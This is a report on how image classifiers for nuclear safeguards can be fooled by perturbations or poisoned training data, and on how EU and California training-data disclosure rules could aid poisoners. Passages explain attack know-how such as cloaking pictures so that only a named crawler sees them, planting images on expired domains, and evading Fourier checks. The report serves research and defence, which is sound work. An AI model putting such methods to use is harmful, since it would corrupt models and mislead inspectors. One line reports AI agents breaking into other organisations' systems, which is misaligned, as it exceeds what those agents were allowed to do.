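Farley, Gastelum and Shead (2022), in *Deep Deception*, a Sandia presentation on AI for safeguards, used a classifier that detects hyperboloid cooling towers, the tall concrete kind with a narrow waist, in photographs. They applied the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes a model's output, to a photograph that the classifier had labelled as a tower. The label changed to "NOT Hyperboloid Cooling Tower". In a second example, they changed the label from "not a tower" to "tower". The perturbations were almost invisible, and the team did not alter the model.

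Missed detections and false alarms would both matter to inspectors. An operator could hide a tower, while someone else could make harmless pictures of a rival country look suspicious, or cause so many false alarms that analysts stop trusting the software.

The demonstration shows that the classifier can fail in this way, but not how often. The researchers chose the examples, and the slides do not give the number of photographs tried or a success rate. The attack normally requires access to the model's internal calculations, but a real operator would have to use a substitute model. The method looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so a website that resized or compressed the picture might undo the change. The demonstration also did not include an analyst, who might have other photographs of the same tower.

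In a 2018 review cited by the think tank RAND, Gilmer and colleagues concluded that many of the attackers imagined in research on attacks against machine learning are unrealistic or contrived. A state that wants to hide a cooling tower has to evade satellites before it needs to fool a classifier.

### Ten photographs among 400

Poisoning would require the operator to get altered photographs into the training data, which is easier because nuclear photographs are rare. Suppose a developer has 400 photographs of a rare object, and an outsider planted ten of them. Those ten are 2.5% of the examples with that label. In a collection of 400 million pictures, an outsider would have to plant ten million to reach the same share.

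As with Nightshade, however, the number of pictures of the same thing matters most. If only 400 of the 400 million images show the rare object, ten false ones still make up 2.5% of that class.

An operator may not need to add any unusual photographs. If the 400 photographs show 20 facilities equally often, each facility appears in 20 of them, or 5%. An operator that supplied all the photographs of its own facility would already control twice the share in the example above.

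Nobody seems to have tested how poisoning such shares of the data would affect a nuclear classifier. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, a small patch mostly failed as a trigger when 1% of the data was poisoned and mostly worked at 5%, so the result at 2.5% is hard to predict.

The scarcity of photographs also makes a poisoned model harder to recognise. If the developer sets aside 100 of them for testing, a classifier that is right 90% of the time will usually score between about 84% and 96%, depending on which photographs are in the test. A fault that affects one kind of container at one plant could easily change the score too little to stand out from this variation.

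An expert could check 400 photographs by hand. At 30 seconds each, this would take three hours and 20 minutes, while 400 million would take about 380 years without a break. The expert could correct false captions and ask where each picture came from, but would not see a well-made perturbation. An automatic search for outliers might not help much either, because the genuine photographs are rare too.

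### Computer-generated containers instead of scraped ones

A developer who doesn't trust public photographs can make artificial ones. In 2022 Sandia published Limbo, a dataset of one million computer-generated images of uranium hexafluoride containers, with a few hundred real photographs for testing. Real photographs are hard to get, according to *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* (Gastelum, Shead and Marshall), because the IAEA keeps its own confidential, companies and governments regard others as sensitive, and some old ones survive only in damaged or obsolete files. Some technologies that inspectors would like to recognise have also never been built widely enough for anyone to photograph them. *Safeguards-Informed Hybrid Imagery Dataset* (Rutkowski, Gastelum and colleagues, 2021), the plan for such a collection,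 points out that staging new photographs is expensive and that expert labelling is slow and prone to error.

The team chose these containers partly because they are common throughout the nuclear fuel industry and their designs are public. The 30B is 30 inches across and carries uranium enriched up to 5%, and the larger 48-type cylinders hold natural or depleted uranium. The researchers built three-dimensional models from published standards and varied their paint, scratches and rust. A program then placed the models at random in panoramic photographs or an artificial oil refinery, set the lighting and camera angle, and produced a picture. The labels are exact because the program sets the position of every container.

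Gastelum and colleagues mainly tested whether a model trained only on artificial images could recognise real containers. For each version of the training data, they trained ten classifiers and averaged the results on the real photographs. They measured precision, the share of flagged pictures that show a container, and recall, the share of container pictures that the model flags.

| Training images | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
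|---|---|---|---|
| 48-type containers | Artificial images | Above 87% | Above 85% |
| 30B containers and empty backgrounds | Real photographs | About 28% | About 50% |
| 30B containers and similar-looking objects | Real photographs | About 58% | About 35% |

Given 100 real photographs of 30B containers among many others, the model trained with empty backgrounds would find 50 and raise about 129 false alarms. It tended to mistake any cylinder for a container. When the researchers added propane tanks, beer kegs and similar objects to the training images as counterexamples, the model would raise only about 25 false alarms but find 35 of the 100 containers. This is not clearly an improvement for inspectors, because they worry most about missing something.

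The gap between artificial and real pictures is large, although the first row of the table concerns a different container from the other two. The researchers also didn't try to maximise the models' performance. Object detectors, which draw a box around each item they recognise, had similar precision and missed fewer containers. They also made strange mistakes, such as labelling a person as a container, so the team added artificial people to later images.

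Gastelum and colleagues conclude that the models are generally learning "the wrong lessons". People easily recognise the containers in both kinds of picture, so the models must rely on details that people ignore. Perturbations exploit such details, and replacing scraped photographs with artificial ones doesn't remove the weakness. Sandia National Laboratories' *Using Object Detection to Train Better Image Classifiers* describes one attempt to address it, in which experts mark the relevant pixels and the model learns little or nothing from the rest.

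Limbo makes poisoning much harder because a facility operator cannot add pictures to it, but some outside material remains. The panoramic backgrounds came from open sources, the refinery and other objects came from an online marketplace, and the classifiers started from networks already trained on other pictures. The real test photographs also came from public sources, so an altered one could distort the measured accuracy. Leaving real photographs out of training may matter little when there are only a few, because the researchers had found earlier that adding a small number to artificial images made almost no difference.

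### What publishing Limbo gives an outsider

Anyone with a free account can download Limbo, including the labels and the test photographs. This helps researchers who have no access to confidential pictures, but it also lets an operator train a stand-in model and use it to prepare perturbations. The published results are also useful to someone with something to hide, because they show which arrangements the models detect poorly. For instance, detectors trained only on single containers performed poorly on containers in rows.

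In 2023, Farley and Katinas published *Deep Deception*, a follow-up report with the same main title as the cooling-tower slides. They made imperceptible changes to a selection of Limbo images, and a highly accurate model misclassified every one. The attack also worked on images with several containers. The 100% success rate is more informative than two examples, but it applies to Limbo's own images and to a model the researchers had trained. It doesn't show how well the same changes would work on an IAEA model that outsiders cannot inspect.

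Farley and Katinas also demonstrated a defence that uses a Fourier transform to separate a picture into coarse and fine patterns. A perturbation can leave an unusual trace in these patterns even when it is invisible in the picture. The check could run on every incoming photograph, but an outsider who knew about it could search for perturbations that leave a more ordinary trace.

An inspectorate could also use Limbo's method to generate a private set of images, with different containers, backgrounds and lighting, instead of using the published ones. A stand-in model that an outsider trained on the published images would then be less like the real model.

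### Checks by people

Expert validation is a safeguard because an expert can recognize a cooling tower whether or not the classifier detects it, but the expert must first receive the photograph. A classifier with 35% recall would withhold 65 of every 100 relevant photographs, and a successful perturbation would add one more. Inspectors could examine a random sample of the rejected photographs to estimate how much the software misses, but they would probably not find one particular photograph this way. If they checked 1% of the rejected photographs, they would have a 1% chance of seeing it.

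Software errors can also affect the judgement of the person who checks them. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, asked people to search for objects in pictures with help from a model that was sometimes wrong. Some kinds of error harmed their performance more than others, and the size of the effect depended on the model's overall accuracy. Experts looking for cooling towers showed effects similar to those in a standard psychology test. On the hardest tower pictures, novices relied on the model more than experts did. Experts therefore give the most useful second opinion when they judge a picture before seeing the model's answer.

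### Satellites, inspections and independent evidence

Satellite images come from companies that the inspected state usually does not control. The IAEA bought 556 images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to Parada and colleagues. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that it bought more than 2,800 in 2025. Analysts compare images of the same place from different dates to find new buildings or signs of mining, and a state can't prevent this by editing its own website.

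A state can hide work from satellites by moving it indoors or underground. Parada and colleagues also warn that states could use AI to forge satellite images, to hide their own activities or incriminate another country. Images bought directly from the satellite's operator are harder to fake than images from a third party. The IAEA accepts tips from third parties, and some of these tips have started investigations. It checks them first, sometimes with no more than "google searches and common sense". Software that does the first reading of genuine images is another possible target, a threat that Jingjie He (2026) discusses in *The emerging AI battlespace*.

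Inspectors can weigh a container, examine its seal or take a soil sample, and no perturbation of an image can change that evidence. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua. But inspectors need permission to enter. In August 2026 they were excavating a suspected reactor site in Syria, where the new government had granted access that the previous one had restricted (Chehayeb and Alsayed (2026), in *UN watchdog excavates suspected Syrian nuclear site as Damascus pledges safeguards*). In June 2026 the IAEA's head said that an interim peace accord gave inspectors access to Iran, two days after an Iranian minister had said there were no plans to admit them (Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). When a state keeps inspectors out, monitoring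 depends more on photographs and satellite images, so any weakness in the software that analyzes them matters more.

Comparing sources gives the best protection if the sources are independent. If an operator had a 20% chance of defeating each of three independent checks, it would defeat all three only 0.8% of the time. The chances do not multiply this way when one action defeats several checks or one party controls several sources. For example, a roof over a storage yard hides it from satellites and most photographers. The same government may also write a facility's declaration, publish the photographs of it and refuse inspectors a visit.

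Similar reasoning applies to measurements inside a plant. *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing* considers an operator who falsifies instrument readings to hide an activity, when inspectors can vouch for only some of the instruments. The false readings have to agree with the true ones, and the paper uses machine learning to estimate how hard that would be. A perturbed photograph likewise has to agree with unaltered pictures of the site, the satellite record and what inspectors have seen there.

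### Whether anyone has poisoned such a system

Both Sandia demonstrations manipulated the input to a trained model. There seems to be no public record of anyone poisoning an image model for nuclear safeguards, even in a laboratory test. Eggers and Sample, who reviewed AI in the related field of nuclear security in 2020, found no studies that ranked the risk of such attacks. They thought the attacks were possible but much less likely than simpler ones, and expected them to become more frequent over the next three to ten years as AI use spread.

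*Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* discusses the more general danger that deliberate falsehoods could compromise open-source analysis, and examines tools for judging whether a source is credible. Someone who knows nothing about machine learning can mislead an analyst with a false document or a staged photograph.

The lack of known attacks is not strong evidence that classifiers would be safe. Attackers have had few targets, because the image tools in regular use mostly review footage from surveillance cameras. A state that wants to hide something can also simply leave the photograph unpublished. The IAEA keeps much of its safeguards information confidential, so an attempt it discovered might never become public.

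## Rules that make developers disclose their image sources

LAION's lists give the exact address of every picture, but someone who wants to poison a commercial model mostly has to guess where its pictures come from. Lawmakers have begun to require more disclosure. Under Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, developers who put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content. A California law, AB 2013, requires something similar. The main aim is to let rights holders find out whether developers used their work, but the same information could help an attacker choose which websites to alter. The summaries published so far contain too little information to help rights holders or attackers much.

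### What developers must list

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, issued on 24 July 2025, contains the official disclosure form. A developer that scraped websites, or had someone else scrape them, must name its crawlers (the programs that visit and copy pages). It must also state what the crawlers are for, how they behave at paywalls and other barriers, what kinds of site they visited, and in which months collection began and ended. Finally, it must list the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. The images in LAION-400M came from 5.6 million domains, so a large company that scraped that many would have to list 560,000 names, and a smaller company 1,000.

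A separate question covers ready-made public datasets. The developer must name and link to each one that exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same kind that it used. This answer can reveal far more than the list of domains, since a developer who names CommonPool, for example, directs readers to 12.8 billion image addresses with their captions.

The Commission lets developers withhold many details, citing the need to protect trade secrets. Developers don't have to identify individual images or say how much came from each source. They give the number of images only as under a million, between a million and a billion, or more than a billion. They need to disclose little about licensed data, and can leave other private datasets unnamed unless these are already publicly known. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped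 a domain that is missing from the list.

The think tank Open Future (2024) had proposed a list that also showed how much each domain contributed, along with the rules a crawler uses to choose its starting pages and the links it follows. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future complains that the Commission watered down much of the detail. The rules for following links would probably have helped an attacker more than the domain names would, because they show how to get a new page crawled.

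### Three summaries for image generators

Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers version 8 of its image generator and later updates. The company reports using more than a billion images and a crawl that began in 2023. When asked to name its crawlers, it answers that "deals are bound by confidentiality obligations". It gives ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites" instead of domain names, a description that fits almost any website. It confirms that it used public image datasets but doesn't name them. The ten LAION-5B pictures that Midjourney 6 appears to have memorised are better evidence of where the company once got its images, although they can't show what version 8 was trained on.

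Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026) is more informative. Microsoft names its crawler, Bingbot, and says it used images and alt text collected between February 2024 and May 2026. It also mentions extensive machine captioning and screening for duplicates and watermarks. An outsider can conclude that the Mill Street photograph was eligible if it was online in those months and the newspaper allowed Bingbot to crawl it, and that altering its pixels would probably work better than falsifying its alt text. They can't tell whether the photograph passed the filters. Microsoft doesn't list the top 10% of domains but describes them as a mix of image hosts, blogs, social platforms, shops and regional portals, dominated by a few large hosts.

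Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, reports in its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) that it used no crawlers for FLUX 3. It obtained data from other companies under confidential agreements and also used some open datasets. The template's questions about scraping cover only data that a developer collected or commissioned. If a supplier had scraped images on its own account and sold them to the developer, neither company would have to list the domains. It is unknown whether any of the FLUX 3 data was obtained this way.

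Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised a way to grade these documents using 242 checks, weighted by importance. Each check earns no, half or full marks. Each document gets two grades, one for how clear, complete and correct the information is, and one for how easily people can find and use it. The table gives the grades from *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which two of the three researchers belong.

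| | Midjourney 8 | Microsoft MAI-Image-2.5 | Black Forest Labs FLUX 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Crawler | Not named | Bingbot | None used |
| Crawling period | 2023 to present | February 2024 to May 2026 | None |
| Domains | Three common endings | Types of site | None |
| Transparency grade | D | C+ | B |
| Usefulness grade | D+ | D+ | C |

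The score excludes checks that don't apply, so a developer that reports no crawling can't lose marks for omitting domains. This may partly explain why FLUX 3 has the best grades of the three, although its summary reveals less than Microsoft's about where the images came from.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027. Nobody could enforce it until 2 August 2026. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries, one of which may not have been intended as a summary, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. By 7 August there were 39, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The tracker now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but have none, including Google's Imagen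 4 Fast and several versions of FLUX.2.

Disclosures have improved less in content than in number. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't say which snapshots they used, so readers couldn't look up which pages were included.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted those that had not published a summary (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A developer that fails to provide a proper summary risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No such fine seems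 to have become public. The Commission is preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, but these concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Even a strict regulator would leave many questions open, because the AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the disclosure form correctly, but not whether particular works were in the training data.

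In California, Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026) gives still less detail about sources. It describes them in broad categories, such as content crawled from the public web, and names no domains or crawlers. Unlike the company's EU summary, it discloses that Midjourney began collecting data in 2022 and that some of the data may be under copyright. The company says it uses any copyrighted data under the American doctrine of fair use.

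### What rights holders and auditors gain

A photographer who doesn't know that a developer copied her pictures can't object, ask for payment or sue. The European Commission also expects the summaries to help people protect their personal data and help companies that build on a model judge how varied its training data were. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article, points out that without summaries, privacy regulators can't assess whether developers trained on sensitive data.

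Once website owners know a crawler's name, they can use a file called robots.txt to tell it which pages to leave alone. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that it would follow such instructions, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025). Owners who don't know the name can block all crawlers, but they would then lose visitors from search engines.

Outsiders who had the addresses of individual pictures found links to suspected abuse material in LAION-5B, passports in CommonPool, domains for sale in all ten of the lists that Carlini and colleagues checked, and the accidental birthday-cake trigger in Conceptual Captions. These findings, described in earlier sections, are the best evidence that openness exposes faults. A list of domain names alone would have revealed the expired domains, and it would let an auditor notice a site known for stolen pictures, but it would reveal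 little else. For example, it would not have revealed the 798 cake pictures with the same caption.

The EU form therefore suits copyright holders better than people looking for poisoned images, though even copyright holders would learn only that a developer took something from a site. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that such policies often miss their aims, partly because they draw too little on research into which disclosures work.

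### How much a list of domains would help an attacker

The security argument for secrecy is that an outsider could use a precise list to choose which sites to alter. Suppose a developer has scraped one in ten of the small websites whose domains have lapsed. An outsider who buys these domains at random needs about ten to get one the developer has scraped, but only one with a complete list. If a domain costs $10 a year, the list saves about $90. The list would be more useful to someone who has to break into websites instead of buying them, because each break-in takes work and risks discovery.

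The outsider can get much of this information elsewhere. Public datasets show which hosts supply the most pictures, and private crawlers draw on the same web. A web server logs every visit, so before planting anything, an outsider who has bought a domain can wait to see whether Bingbot visits. But the log covers only that site and doesn't show whether a picture passed the filters. The published list would be better evidence of that, because it covers only domains whose content the developer used in training.

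The list would also arrive too late for an outsider to affect the finished model by swapping pictures. A summary is due by the day a model goes on the EU market, when its main training is over and the developer already has its own copies of the pictures. A swap could affect the developer's next model only if the developer revisits the same site, which is likely for large sites and less certain for small ones. LAION's lists differ because each new user downloads the pictures again.

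Image sources that developers keep secret can also leak. PPC Land's *Meta leaked scraping list reveals massive content harvesting operation* describes a leaked list of sites that Meta scraped, which included niche forums and personal blogs. Outsiders can post on such forums and can sometimes buy such blogs. The article also reports that more than 35% of the world's top 1,000 websites now block OpenAI's crawler. If large sites drop out, smaller ones will make up more of what remains, and outsiders who want to spread poisoned data have no reason to block crawlers from their own sites.

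Disclosing domain names alone therefore seems to add little risk. Disclosing the crawler's name may add more, because it helps an outsider feed that crawler manipulated images without anyone else noticing.

### Showing a crawler a different picture

When a program requests a picture from a website, it normally identifies itself in a line of text called the user agent, for example as Firefox or Bingbot. The website also receives the numerical internet address that the request came from. The site's owner can set a rule that sends one file to Bingbot and another to everyone else. Because anybody can type a false user agent, some crawler operators publish the internet addresses they use or let owners look up the name registered for an address. This helps owners block impostors, but it also helps an attacker make sure that a false picture reaches the real crawler. A crawler without a known name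 may still be recognizable because it requests thousands of files at a steady pace.

The new owner of the newspaper's domain could use such a rule to send a false picture only to img2dataset, the usual program for downloading images from a list of addresses. Anyone who checked the address in a browser would see the original stop sign. A hash would not help if the site had already sent the publisher the false picture in the same way. Artists could use the same trick to give crawlers a Nightshade version and human visitors a clean one, although a scraper posing as a browser would get the clean one.

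The trick is riskier with Bingbot because Microsoft uses it for search as well as training, so the false picture might turn up in search results, where people could notice it.

A collector can test for this by downloading a random sample of its pictures again from an unrelated internet address, with the crawler identifying itself as a web browser. If the collector rechecks 1% of its pictures and an outsider has planted 1,000, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the outsider has planted only three, the chance of missing them all is 97%. The collector also has to distinguish planted pictures from harmless differences, which are common because websites routinely send different sizes and formats to different devices. Hiding the crawler's identity, even for a security check, also breaks the convention that lets website owners refuse it.

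Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, asks website owners to feed AI crawlers deliberately faulty material. Its anonymous organisers say they want to damage AI systems. The project targets text and code, not images, and nobody has shown that it has changed any model. Developers can also look for material from a known public source and remove it, much as LightShed's detector was trained on the output of public tools.

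### From domain names to signed records

Developers could disclose more than the EU requires. The table compares four levels by what they would give an auditor and an attacker.

| What the developer publishes | What an auditor can do | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | See which sites supplied content | A shortlist of sites to buy, break into or post on |
| Full addresses and captions | Inspect the pictures that are still online, and search for faults | The exact pictures and captions to target, and confirmation that a planted picture got in |
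| Addresses, captions and hashes | Also tell whether a picture has changed since collection | The same targets, but swapped pictures fail wherever users check the hashes |
| Signed provenance records | See who vouched for a picture and what edits they recorded | Little about where to strike, but a chance to sign false pictures in their own name |

Full addresses help auditors and attackers the most. A developer that publishes them has good reason to add hashes, which help auditors and mostly hinder attackers. Full addresses also lead readers to people's résumés and medical records, so privacy is probably a stronger objection to publishing every address than poisoning is. A developer could avoid some of this exposure by answering questions about one site or picture at a time, as the Commission recommends for domains, or by showing the full list only to auditors.

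Signed records, by contrast, travel with the picture. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include camera makers and software companies. A camera or editing program attaches a record that describes how the picture was made and contains the picture's hash. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the record. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, then compute the picture's hash and compare it with the one in the record. If someone has changed the picture or the record, the check fails.

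This would help against the buyer of an expired domain, who could not sign in the newspaper's name without its secret key. A collector could reject any new picture at an old address unless the original signer had signed it. Unlike a plain hash, the standard also allows for honest editing, since a program that resizes a picture can add a signed entry recording the change. But most pictures on the web have no such record, and many websites remove it when they process an upload, so a collector that insisted on signatures would lose nearly all of its data.

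A valid signature shows where a picture came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that the picture is true. An artist can sign a picture altered with Nightshade, and a photographer can point a signing camera at a screen that displays a fake. The operator of a nuclear plant could sign every photograph of its own site, including those it had altered to hide a container, and every signature would be valid.
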